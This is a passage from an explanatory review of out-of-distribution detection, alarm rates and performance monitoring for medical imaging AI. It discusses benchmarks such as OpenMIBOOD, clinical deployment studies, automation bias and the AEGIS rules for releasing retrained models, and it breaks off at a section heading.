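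Detection was poor when the network outlined only a small volume of suspected tumour. Among chest scans with less than about 4.3 ml outlined, a forest ensemble trained on all four kinds of outlier missed 69% of the pulmonary embolism scans and 54% of the COVID-negative ones. Forests trained specifically for each kind missed only 6% and 17%.

RF-Deep also needs lung cancer scans that represent the hospital's normal variation. CT software can produce smoother or sharper images from the same measurements, depending on a setting called the reconstruction kernel. When the researchers left one group of kernels out of the detector's training, the detector wrongly flagged about 43% of lung cancer scans made with those kernels. They attribute these false alarms to other differences between the scans that happened to coincide with the choice of kernel. Leaving out a scanner manufacturer caused false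 alarms on at most about 10% of scans.

Developers who have no example outliers can try to make some. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine visual information at several scales and generate artificial outliers that are hard to distinguish from known diseases. They report that their method detects unknown diseases better than existing methods on three public datasets. The approach assumes that the artificial outliers differ from known diseases in some of the same ways that real unknown diseases do.

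### Detectors built on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of data and used for many tasks. Vision-language models are foundation models trained on images with matching text, such as pathology slides with their reports. They convert images and text into lists of features, and training makes the features of matching pairs similar. A detector can therefore compare a scan with written descriptions of the diagnoses the system is meant to recognise, and flag the scan if its features don't resemble those of any description.

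Ju, Zhou and colleagues compared seven medical vision-language models in three medical fields in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025). Their tests included unfamiliar diagnoses, changes in image quality or type, and everyday photographs. They also replaced simple descriptions with more detailed ones covering the disease, the lesion's appearance, the image type and the body part. A general-purpose language model wrote these descriptions, and clinicians checked them.

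The more detailed descriptions improved detection in some tests, particularly when the image quality or type had changed. But the conference's reviewers pointed out that the gains varied between models, and that some versions became worse at detecting photographs. Ju and colleagues replied that the gains were uneven mainly because of pretraining. Many of the models had been specialised on medical images, which made them less effective at distinguishing photographs. More medical training can therefore make a model worse at detecting images that a person would reject immediately.

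For pathology, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, developed ZIO, which needs only a written description and one example slide for each known diagnosis. The foundation model converts both into lists of features of length 1, and ZIO combines them into a prototype:

prototype = norm(½ × example slide + ½ × description)

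where "norm" rescales the result to length 1. ZIO then calculates the cosine similarity between a new slide and each prototype, which is 1 if their features point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It flags the slide if even the highest similarity is below a threshold.

Averaging the two sources can correct for peculiarities of the example slide. Suppose the first feature describes the disease and the second describes the staining. The description has the features (1, 0), and a strongly stained example slide has (0.6, 0.8), so the prototype is (0.89, 0.45). The table shows the similarity of two new slides:

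| New slide | To the example slide alone | To the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| **Same disease, different staining (1, 0)** | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| **Different disease, same staining (0, 1)** | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With the example slide alone, the wrong disease looks more familiar than the right one. The prototype reverses the order.

Kahya and colleagues tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five sources. The known diagnoses in the main tests were the two most common types of lung cancer. The comparison here is with the Mahalanobis distance, one of 40 other detectors in the study:

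| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | ZIO |
|---|---|---|
| **Brain cancer (glioblastoma)** | 0.949 | 0.989 |
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.911 | 0.966 |
| **Breast cancer** | 0.936 | 0.955 |
| **Benign lung conditions that resemble cancer** | 0.744 | 0.973 |
| **Rare lung cancers** | 0.797 | 0.870 |

Rare lung cancers were the hardest group to identify, yet they are a likely reason a hospital would want such a detector. The benign slides came from a different collection than the familiar cancers, so differences in preparation may have made them easier to identify.

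The results also depended on the foundation model. The table shows results with a model that describes the whole slide at once. With a model that describes small patches separately, ZIO's AUROC for one set of colon cancer slides fell from 0.987 to 0.812.

The comparison may favour ZIO, which works directly on the foundation model's features. The researchers applied the other detectors to a second network, trained on those features to distinguish the two lung cancers. This network could have discarded information about other diseases, just as the last hidden layer of a chest X-ray network may discard information about pacemakers. A Mahalanobis distance calculated directly from the foundation model's features might have done better.

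### When pretraining already includes the outliers

ZIO's detector is "training-free", but the foundation model that supplies its features was trained on a large collection of pathology images and text. That collection probably included common diseases such as breast and colon cancer, so these diseases may not be new to the foundation model even though they are OOD for a lung cancer classifier.

The same problem can arise with smaller models. Wollek and colleagues started CheXNet with weights from a network trained on ImageNet, then trained it on chest films. They used ImageNet photographs as example outliers, so the network had already learned to distinguish the contents of images that the detector treated as unfamiliar. This didn't affect their test images, which were radiographs, but it may have made the photographs more useful as examples.

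A model that has learned what breast cancer looks like can represent it differently from lung cancer, which makes the two easier for a detector to separate. But the model could give a new disease nearly the same features as a known one. Tests on common cancers may therefore overestimate how well the detector would work on a disease that is absent from the pretraining data. If the pretraining data include the test cancer, excluding it only from the detector's own examples or from the labels of the diagnostic task doesn't remove this bias.

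## What do detectors miss, and how often do they raise false alarms?

The studies of individual detectors used different scans, networks and definitions of "unfamiliar", so their AUROCs can't be used to rank the detectors. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors directly on the same three medical classifiers. All 24 work on a trained network without retraining it.

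### Twenty-four detectors on the same images

The first classifier sorts small crops of stained tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The second names the surgical instrument in a video frame from a gallbladder operation. The third separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on brain MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues collected unfamiliar images for each classifier and sorted them into three grades:

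| | Tissue | Instruments | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | Other slide scanners | Smoke from cauterised tissue | Another scanner, another type of MRI sequence |
| **Near-OOD** | Other cancers, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| **Far-OOD** | Cell samples with other stains | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | Heart and abdomen |

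They ranked the detectors by AUROC on the near-OOD images, because a missed warning there could most easily lead to a misdiagnosis. The table shows the five best methods and, for comparison, the maximum softmax probability:

| AUROC, near-OOD | Tissue | Instruments | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mahalanobis, weighted over all layers** | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| **ViM** | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
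| **Residual** | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| **Mahalanobis, last hidden layer** | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| **Nearest neighbour** | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| **Maximum softmax probability** | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |

Residual measures how far an image's features extend in the directions where the training features varied least. ViM combines this measure with the network's logits.

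The winning detector's lead is partly due to tuning. It sets its layer weights by logistic regression on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading. They also tuned the other methods' settings on a held-out share of the near-OOD images, so none of the figures shows how well a detector works when it is tuned without any shifted images. The winning detector separated one group of tissue crops almost perfectly when the cancer, species, laboratory and scanner all differed from those of the training crops. It did much worse on another group, which showed a different cancer but came from the same species, laboratory and scanner. Much of its success therefore seems to come from recognising how an image was made, and less from recognising a new disease.

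Methods that used only features performed best on all three benchmarks. Their average AUROC was 0.66 for tissue, 0.71 for instruments and 0.92 for brain scans, compared with 0.56, 0.49 and 0.52 for methods that used only probabilities or logits. The instrument classifier's confidence could mislead because it was sometimes higher on unfamiliar images. When the classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from operations on pigs, which showed robotic instruments that were not in its training data.

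Smoke was harder to detect than a new instrument. Nearest-neighbour detection had an AUROC of only 0.34 for smoky frames, so it usually ranked them as more normal than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often lies away from the instrument, so the classifier may barely represent it. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one far below it. The data split listed in the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* suggests another cause. All the clear test frames came from one operation that was absent from training, while four of the five operations with smoky test frames had also supplied training frames. The smoky frames may have ranked as more normal because they shared patients and cameras with the training frames.

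The methods ranked differently on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, where those based on probabilities or logits tended to do better than those based on features. ViM came closest to working on both kinds of image, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the medical benchmarks and 0.72 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep their features in more compact groups, but they did not test this.

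### Choosing a detector in advance

The ranking depends on more than the type of image. In November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on photographs while varying the network design, the training method and the severity of the shift. With convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. With transformers, a newer design, the scores that did best under larger shifts were mostly those that measure what remains of the features after a simple reconstruction, as Residual does.

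Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which detectors would work well from the network alone, without any unfamiliar images. In a well-trained classifier, the last-layer features of each class tend to gather tightly around their average, a pattern called neural collapse. They measured eight aspects of this pattern and used them to shortlist detectors for each network. When they moved from one convolutional design to another, the average gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice.

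A hospital would gain less than these figures suggest. Each shortlist had about eight detectors, and the comparison counted only the best one. A hospital couldn't identify that detector without unfamiliar scans to test them on. For transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

### Gross outliers need little machinery

The choice of detector may hardly matter when images are entirely the wrong kind. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in 2026, compared a detector using VUNO's 39 hand-made features with a ResNet-18 on 61,143 images. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 for separating ordinary retinal photographs from everything else, including other kinds of retinal image. A technician could also check which features had led the feature-based detector to reject an image.

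*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports that the simple software took 31 milliseconds per image and the network took 183, but the network spent 173 of those milliseconds loading the model and the image. If a hospital keeps the model in memory, as it presumably would, the remaining work takes 10 milliseconds for the network and 16 for the simple software. The accuracy figures are also slightly inflated, because two of the four collections in the external test had supplied training images too. Even so, the study is good evidence that a hospital can catch misdirected images with little computing time, though it didn't test a new camera or an unknown eye disease.

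### Red ink, black ink and the Invisible Gorilla

Anthony and colleagues found that detectors were often better at noticing small foreign objects that looked like the part of the image the classifier relies on than ones that looked different. This is an exception to researchers' usual assumption that an image is easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. The team calls this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after an experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

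Their main test used a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. They trained it on photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts (cards that some photographers place beside the lesion), then tested whether detectors could recognise photographs that contained ink or a chart. The lesions were reddish brown on average, so red ink resembled them, unlike green, purple or black ink. The researchers labelled 11,355 images from three public collections by the colour of the foreign object. They compared 40 detectors, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks that also included chest X-rays and factory photographs of pills and metal nuts.

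The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Nearest-neighbour detection reached an AUROC of 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the other colours. Across the ink and chart photographs, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour didn't match the lesion, while methods based on the network's confidence lost 1.5. The best feature-based method still did better on charts whose colours didn't match the lesion, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.77 for the best confidence-based method.

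Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in other ways, for example because they came from a different clinic. Anthony and colleagues therefore digitally recoloured the red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. All 17 feature-based methods did better on the charts with the lesion colour, most of them by 2 to 5 points.

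The chest X-ray experiment changed the appearance of the classifier's target, an enlarged heart, instead of the foreign object. The heart appears bright on a film, and the foreign objects were squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, and AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest. The researchers then darkened the heart in every training film and trained new classifiers. This made dark squares easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest. The range of squares was the same both times, so the reversal must come from the change to the training films.

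The objects that detectors overlooked were not harmless. Purple ink lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

Anthony and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's features. They identified the directions in which the training features vary most and measured how well each one separated objects that matched the lesion's colour from objects that didn't. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, so a large change of colour may barely raise the distance.

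This account is probably incomplete, because five of the 40 detectors were separate models that never used the classifier's features, yet they still lost 6.8 points on average, though results varied widely. One of the five, based on a diffusion model, was the only detector of the 40 whose performance did not drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. Some of the effect may therefore come from the training images themselves, regardless of which features the classifier uses.

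The explanation did suggest a remedy. The researchers took the five directions that best separated the two colour groups and removed them from every image's features before calculating the distance:

F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F

Here F is the image's list of features, the columns of U are the five directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves F unchanged. The researchers found the directions using photographs with colour charts and tested the result on photographs with ink. The gap between the colours shrank notably for several feature-based methods. However, finding the directions required labelled examples of foreign objects in both colour groups, so the remedy suits a problem developers already know about.

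Training the classifier on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation was less reliable. Strong alterations narrowed the gap for nearest-neighbour detection from about 16 points to 10 but lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points. For another detector, they mainly made matching colours harder to detect.

### Unfamiliar scans or wrong answers?

All these figures are based on the assumption that a detector should flag every unfamiliar image. Gutbrod and colleagues defend that aim even when only the scanner has changed. They argue that because medical training data are often scarce, developers may be unable to make a classifier robust to the change, and detecting it can then help more. Jaeger and colleagues object that most researchers say they want to prevent wrong outputs but test something else. Under the usual test, a detector scores better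 for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier got it wrong.

One proposal is to score detectors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of images the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, and lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four scans wrong. If the detector ranks that scan as the most suspicious, the error rate is 25% with all four scans accepted and zero with three, two or one, averaging about 6%. If it ranks that scan as the least suspicious, the error rates are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, averaging 52%. AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a detector can't get a good score merely because the classifier makes extra mistakes that are easy to catch.

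By this measure, no method from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability across a realistic range of failures. OOD detectors did best only when the images were very different from the training images, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Most of the tests used photographs, but one used tumour patches from Camelyon17. With a transformer, the average error rate on patches from an unfamiliar hospital was 6.3% for the softmax probability and 9.5% for the Mahalanobis distance.

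In *OpenMIBOOD*, the same softmax probability was close to chance at detecting OOD images. The results are compatible because a classifier can be right about an image it should never have received. The instrument classifier was more confident about "no instrument" on pictures of bowel polyps than on familiar frames, which is a failure of OOD detection. But according to the supplement, only ten of the 1,000 polyp pictures contain an instrument, so the confident answer was nearly always correct. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 1,000 pictures, even though a perfect failure detector would accept almost all of them.

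Some shifts, however, obscure the evidence needed to label an image correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues describe two, though not in reply to Jaeger and colleagues. The brain CT scans come from the same people as the MRI scans and have the same diagnoses, but brain shrinkage, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, is less visible on CT. In the frames with heavy smoke, the instrument can no longer be seen clearly, although its label hasn't changed.

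A model can still give the right answer in such cases by luck. About 77% of the familiar brain scans came from healthy people. If the proportion were the same among the CT scans, a model that answered "healthy" every time would be right about three times in four without using the scans at all. Judging detectors by wrong outputs would count those lucky guesses as successes, even though a doctor has no reason to rely on them. A scan that lacks the evidence the model needs should therefore trigger a warning even when the model's answer is right. There is a stronger case for judging detectors by wrong outputs when a shift leaves the evidence intact, as most changes of scanner do.

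### What familiar scans alone can't teach

A detector normally learns from familiar scans only, without examples of the unfamiliar ones it has to detect. If a scan could be either familiar or unfamiliar, some errors are unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even if the two groups never overlap, because any finite set of training scans fits infinitely many possible boundaries, and a scan just beside a training scan could lie on either side.

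Detection becomes possible under further assumptions. The simplest is that every unfamiliar scan lies more than some known distance τ from every scan the familiar source could produce. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training scan and flag the rest. Suppose a scan is a single number, τ is 0.5, and the training scans are 2.0, 2.3 and 5.1. The detector accepts values from 1.5 to 2.8 and from 4.6 to 5.6. It never misses an unfamiliar scan, but it may wrongly flag a familiar one at 3.5. More training scans fill such gaps and reduce false alarms.

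The number of training scans needed can grow enormously with the number of dimensions, just as a grid with ten points along each side has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. If the familiar scans lie within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many training scans are enough. Otherwise, the detector still learns eventually, but no fixed number of scans is enough for every possible source.

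They also show when Elton's method of accepting any scan within the convex hull of the training scans works. It becomes reliable as training scans accumulate if the familiar scans fill a region without dents or holes, with a continuous spread of cases, and no unfamiliar scan lies inside that region. Again, no fixed number of scans is always enough. These conditions do not hold for the model trained only on small children and elderly adults.

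These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are less difficult than the worst case. But it is hard to assume a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scans when the unfamiliar ones come from a slightly different machine.

### When few scans are unfamiliar

Unfamiliar scans, like disease in a screening clinic, may be so rare that most alarms are false even with a good detector. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how many of the other 9,900 scans it wrongly flags:

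| Familiar scans wrongly flagged | False alarms | All alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 1,980 | 2,075 | 4.6% |
| **2%** | 198 | 293 | 32% |
| **0.2%** | 20 | 115 | 83% |

In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar scans, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of familiar scans it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

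The detector in the first row of the table is reasonably good by the standards of the literature. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scans follow bell curves with the same spread, catching 95% of unfamiliar scans while wrongly flagging 20% of familiar ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. AdverX-Ray had almost the same average AUROC for unfamiliar X-ray machines. Raising the threshold until the detector wrongly flags only 2% of familiar scans would reduce the share of unfamiliar scans it catches from 95% to about 67%. Matching the second row would require an AUROC above 0.99.

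This problem is hard to see in test collections because they contain so many unfamiliar images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the average unfamiliar collection was 3 times as large as the familiar test set for brain scans, 24 times as large for tissue and 59 times as large for instruments. *OpenMIBOOD* acknowledges in its supplement that clinics mostly receive familiar images and that false alarms can make a system unusable. If half of the hospital's scans were unfamiliar, 83% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be right. The share of unfamiliar scans might come close to half after a hospital replaces its scanners, but not in an ordinary month.

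An alarm can also flag a scan that is unfamiliar but that the diagnostic model reads correctly, so there is no error to fix. If the model misreads 40 of the 100 unfamiliar scans, and the detector flags those 40 at the same rate as the other 60, only 38 of the 2,075 alarms are for misread unfamiliar scans.

The value of such a detector depends on how much worse a missed scan is than a false alarm. The detector in the first row raises 1,980 false alarms to catch 95 unfamiliar scans, so it helps the hospital only if missing an unfamiliar scan is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, missing one would have to be only about twice as bad.

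## What happens to warnings in a hospital, and who requires them?

A warning helps a patient only if it changes how the case is handled. The software can withhold the diagnostic model's output, show the output with a warning, or refer the case to a specialist. All three take time, and because unfamiliar scans are usually rare, false alarms can take up much of it.

### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

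*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when a system withheld its output at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes and had been sending the images to an eye specialist, sometimes waiting up to ten weeks for a reply. Google's system could grade an image within minutes, but it rejected any below a set quality to avoid giving unreliable grades. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

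Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, which lets the pupils widen and gives a better photograph. Nurses retook rejected pictures while other patients waited. If the second attempt also failed, the rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist, often at another site on another day. For some patients that meant a long journey and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated at having to refer people whose eyes looked healthy to them, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would review the rejected photographs and the patient's records before the patient had to travel.

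Beede and colleagues studied how the Thai clinics worked and didn't measure accuracy, although Elton had cited the trials as a failure of accuracy. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. Among 7,651 patients in Thailand, the system had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease. So a system can burden a clinic by rejecting pictures even if it is accurate on the rest.

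The harm from rejecting an image depends on who would otherwise read it. In a radiology department, a radiologist reads the scan anyway, so a rejection only takes away the software's help. The Thai clinics wanted the software because they had no specialist on site to read the images.

### Does a displayed warning improve decisions?

Showing the output with a warning avoids the journey, but it relies on the reader to give the output the right weight. People tend to trust a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement would have been better, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, and showed them suggested categories supposedly from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

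| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group did much worse when given a wrong suggestion. Nothing marked the wrong suggestions as doubtful, so the experiment resembles a silent failure and doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

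Studies that displayed a model's probabilities to readers have had mixed results. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues showed readers a probability for each possible diagnosis of a skin lesion, and the readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. When the researchers supplied misleading probabilities, both experts and beginners did worse. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists a model's probabilities for chest X-rays. The radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, although the model alone was more accurate than most of them. The probabilities helped when they were close to 0 or 1 and hurt when they were intermediate.

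That last result casts doubt on displaying uncertainty as a solution. A radiologist who ignored an uninformative probability would do as well as before, so those in the experiment must have given it too much weight. Outside medicine, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence made people follow it more when it was confident, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. They could correct the model only if they had information it lacked.

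These experiments showed readers the model's uncertainty about which known answer was right. A warning that a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine may be harder to act on because it doesn't suggest which part of the output is wrong.

A reader must also be able to disagree with the system. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that a clinician's involvement is no safeguard by itself. Clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. A warning tells clinicians a little more about the system but takes up some of the time they have to assess its outputs.

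### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

Referring a doubtful case to clinicians keeps the model's output out of the decision. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their software uses past cases to learn the confidence levels at which the model tends to be right more often than clinicians, and sends cases at other levels to clinicians. On archived British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, missed no more cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

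The rule is based on what a given confidence level meant in past cases. If a software upgrade shifts all the scores, as it did in the Scottish mammography study, the rule may send the wrong cases to clinicians. The researchers also calculated the result from existing readings, so radiologists who knew they were receiving only the difficult cases might have behaved differently.

A hospital can use a separate monitor to check an AI product whose workings it can't inspect. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which estimates the uncertainty of individual predictions from software that detects bleeding in the brain. The brief also gives guidance on how to respond when the monitor flags a case for reduced accuracy. Hospitals need this guidance as much as the monitor, because without an agreed response each radiologist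 has to decide what to do about a flag.

### Monitoring the whole stream

Some changes appear only across many scans. A hospital can monitor features of the images, the metadata stored with them (such as the scanner model, its settings and the patient's age), and the model's outputs. Monitoring these doesn't require confirmed diagnoses, so the results are available at once.

A common test for one numerical feature is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the share of cases below each possible value in the reference data and in a recent batch, and takes the largest gap:

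D = max |F_recent(v) − F_reference(v)|

Suppose 50% of the reference patients but only 40% of recent ones are under 60, and the difference is smaller at every other age. Then D, the largest gap, is 0.10. With 10,000 reference patients and a batch of 100, chance alone produces a gap above 0.14 about 5% of the time, so the test gives no warning. With a batch of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.045, and the same age difference triggers a warning. A large hospital will therefore detect many changes that are too small to matter.

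Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined all three sources of evidence in *CheXstray*, an early monitoring system for chest X-rays. It compared recent metadata, codes from a variational autoencoder and the classifier's output probabilities with reference data, and merged the results into one score. In simulations with two public datasets, the score closely followed the classifier's performance without using new diagnoses. However, the researchers created the drift themselves, and a score can follow performance well when the simulated changes are large enough to reduce that performance.

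In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether drift detectors could pick up the arrival of COVID-19 in a hospital's stream of chest X-rays. The classifier's overall performance stayed about the same, so monitoring performance alone would have missed the change in patients. Whether a drift detector detected the change depended heavily on the number of X-rays and on which patients they came from.

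Vasiliuk and colleagues had found the same mismatch between detected changes and loss of accuracy when they tested single scans from a new MRI scanner. An input monitor can also miss a fall in accuracy, for example after radiologists adopt a new definition of a disease. A 2026 article in BMJ Future Health calls such a change in the relation between image and diagnosis concept drift, and distinguishes it from covariate drift and target drift (prevalence shift). The article, which involves the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, adds that the choice of response depends on how fast and how severe the drift is. When an input monitor raises an alarm, it is therefore sensible to obtain diagnoses for a sample of recent cases and measure the model's accuracy on them before changing it.

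### What hospitals monitor now

Stanford HAI reports that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. There is also little evidence from before deployment. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on patient outcomes such as death or readmission.

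The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, began a recognition programme called ARCH-AI in 2024. Departments that take part keep an inventory of their AI products, appoint a group to oversee them, test each product locally before use and monitor it afterwards. The ACR's Assess-AI registry helps with monitoring by collecting the software's outputs, comparing them with radiologists' reports and recording details such as scanner type. A department can then see where agreement falls and how it compares with other departments.

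Checking the software against radiologists' reports is quicker than waiting for confirmed diagnoses, but the reports aren't independent if the radiologist saw the software's answer first. Automation bias can lead the radiologist to repeat the software's mistake, and the report then counts as agreement. The radiologist and the software can also miss the same cancer. Comparing a sample of outputs with later biopsies or follow-up scans would reveal some of these errors, though months later.

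A hospital also has to decide what to do when monitoring gives a bad result. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, argue that monitoring should support decisions about which systems to update. Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, want monitoring to include systematic feedback from physicians. *ReclAIm* (2025) is a more automated prototype, in which software agents monitor image classifiers and retrain them when their performance declines. A retrained model may have new faults, so someone must decide whether it is fit for release.

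### AEGIS: separate decisions for the new model and the old

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) proposes a set of rules for that decision. Each time a manufacturer retrains a model, the system, from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, tests the new version on a fixed set of cases that is never used for training, then makes one of four release decisions. The table gives the rules for a model that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. AEGIS applies them from the top and stops at the first that fits.

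| Decision | Rule in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| **Reject** | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| **Clinical review** | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
| **Conditional approval** | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored features have changed, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| **Approve** | None of the above |

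A separate alarm goes off if the sensitivity of the model already in use falls below 0.65 on new patients or too far below its result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the monitored features have changed. "Approve" with an alarm means that the new version is ready and the old one may be failing. The worst combination is "reject" with an alarm, because the hospital then has a doubtful model and no replacement.

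The rules set out in the March preprint by Afdideh and colleagues have a gap. A batch in which 80% of the features had changed would fall above the range for conditional approval but below the alarm limit, so the new version could receive full approval with no alarm. The researchers call all their thresholds illustrative, and a manufacturer could easily close this gap.

In the sepsis test, the researchers retrained the model ten times and designed several batches to trigger particular decisions. AEGIS approved the first five retrained versions, which used ordinary data. It gave conditional approval when half of a batch came from a second hospital and 14 of the 34 monitored features changed. It rejected the last version and raised the alarm after the researchers corrupted 25,000 records and sensitivity fell to 0.428. AEGIS also made two decisions that look inconsistent, sending a version with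 a sensitivity of 0.702 for clinical review but approving the next one at 0.697. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler form of their rules would have sent both for review.

A test on unaltered records is more informative. For each batch size, the researchers drew 100 batches from the original hospital and 100 from the second one. They flagged a batch if at least 30% of its features had changed.

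| Patients in each batch | AUROC | Second-hospital batches flagged | Original-hospital batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| **100** | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| **200** | 1.00 | 11% | 0% |
| **500** | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

With 100 patients, the scores separated the hospitals perfectly, but no score reached the threshold. Larger batches made the same differences statistically significant in more features. A threshold therefore has to suit the batch size, and a small hospital might wait months to see 500 patients. The test shows only that AEGIS could recognise another hospital, because the researchers didn't report whether the sepsis model was less accurate there.

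The second application was a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI. AEGIS tested each new version on the same 200 scans, all taken after treatment, and rejected it if its average Dice score was below 0.676 or below that of the last approved version. It approved five versions, the best with a score of 0.742. As the researchers added more scans taken before surgery, the score on the 200 test scans fell to about 0.70, and AEGIS rejected the last five versions. This check helps protect against a model that improves on new cases but gets worse on old ones.

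The alarm was less convincing. In this application it went off whenever the Dice score on a new batch was lower than on the previous one. This happened three times, after falls of 0.003, 0.023 and 0.010, but scores varied so much between patients that chance could explain all three. The score rose at the largest change in the data, from scans taken after treatment to scans taken before surgery, so the alarm did not go off. That is reasonable for an alarm about accuracy, but the alarm also needed expert outlines of every new scan. The test of drift detection without diagnoses used only patient records, so AEGIS has not yet been shown to detect a new scanner from images alone.

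### What US and European rules require

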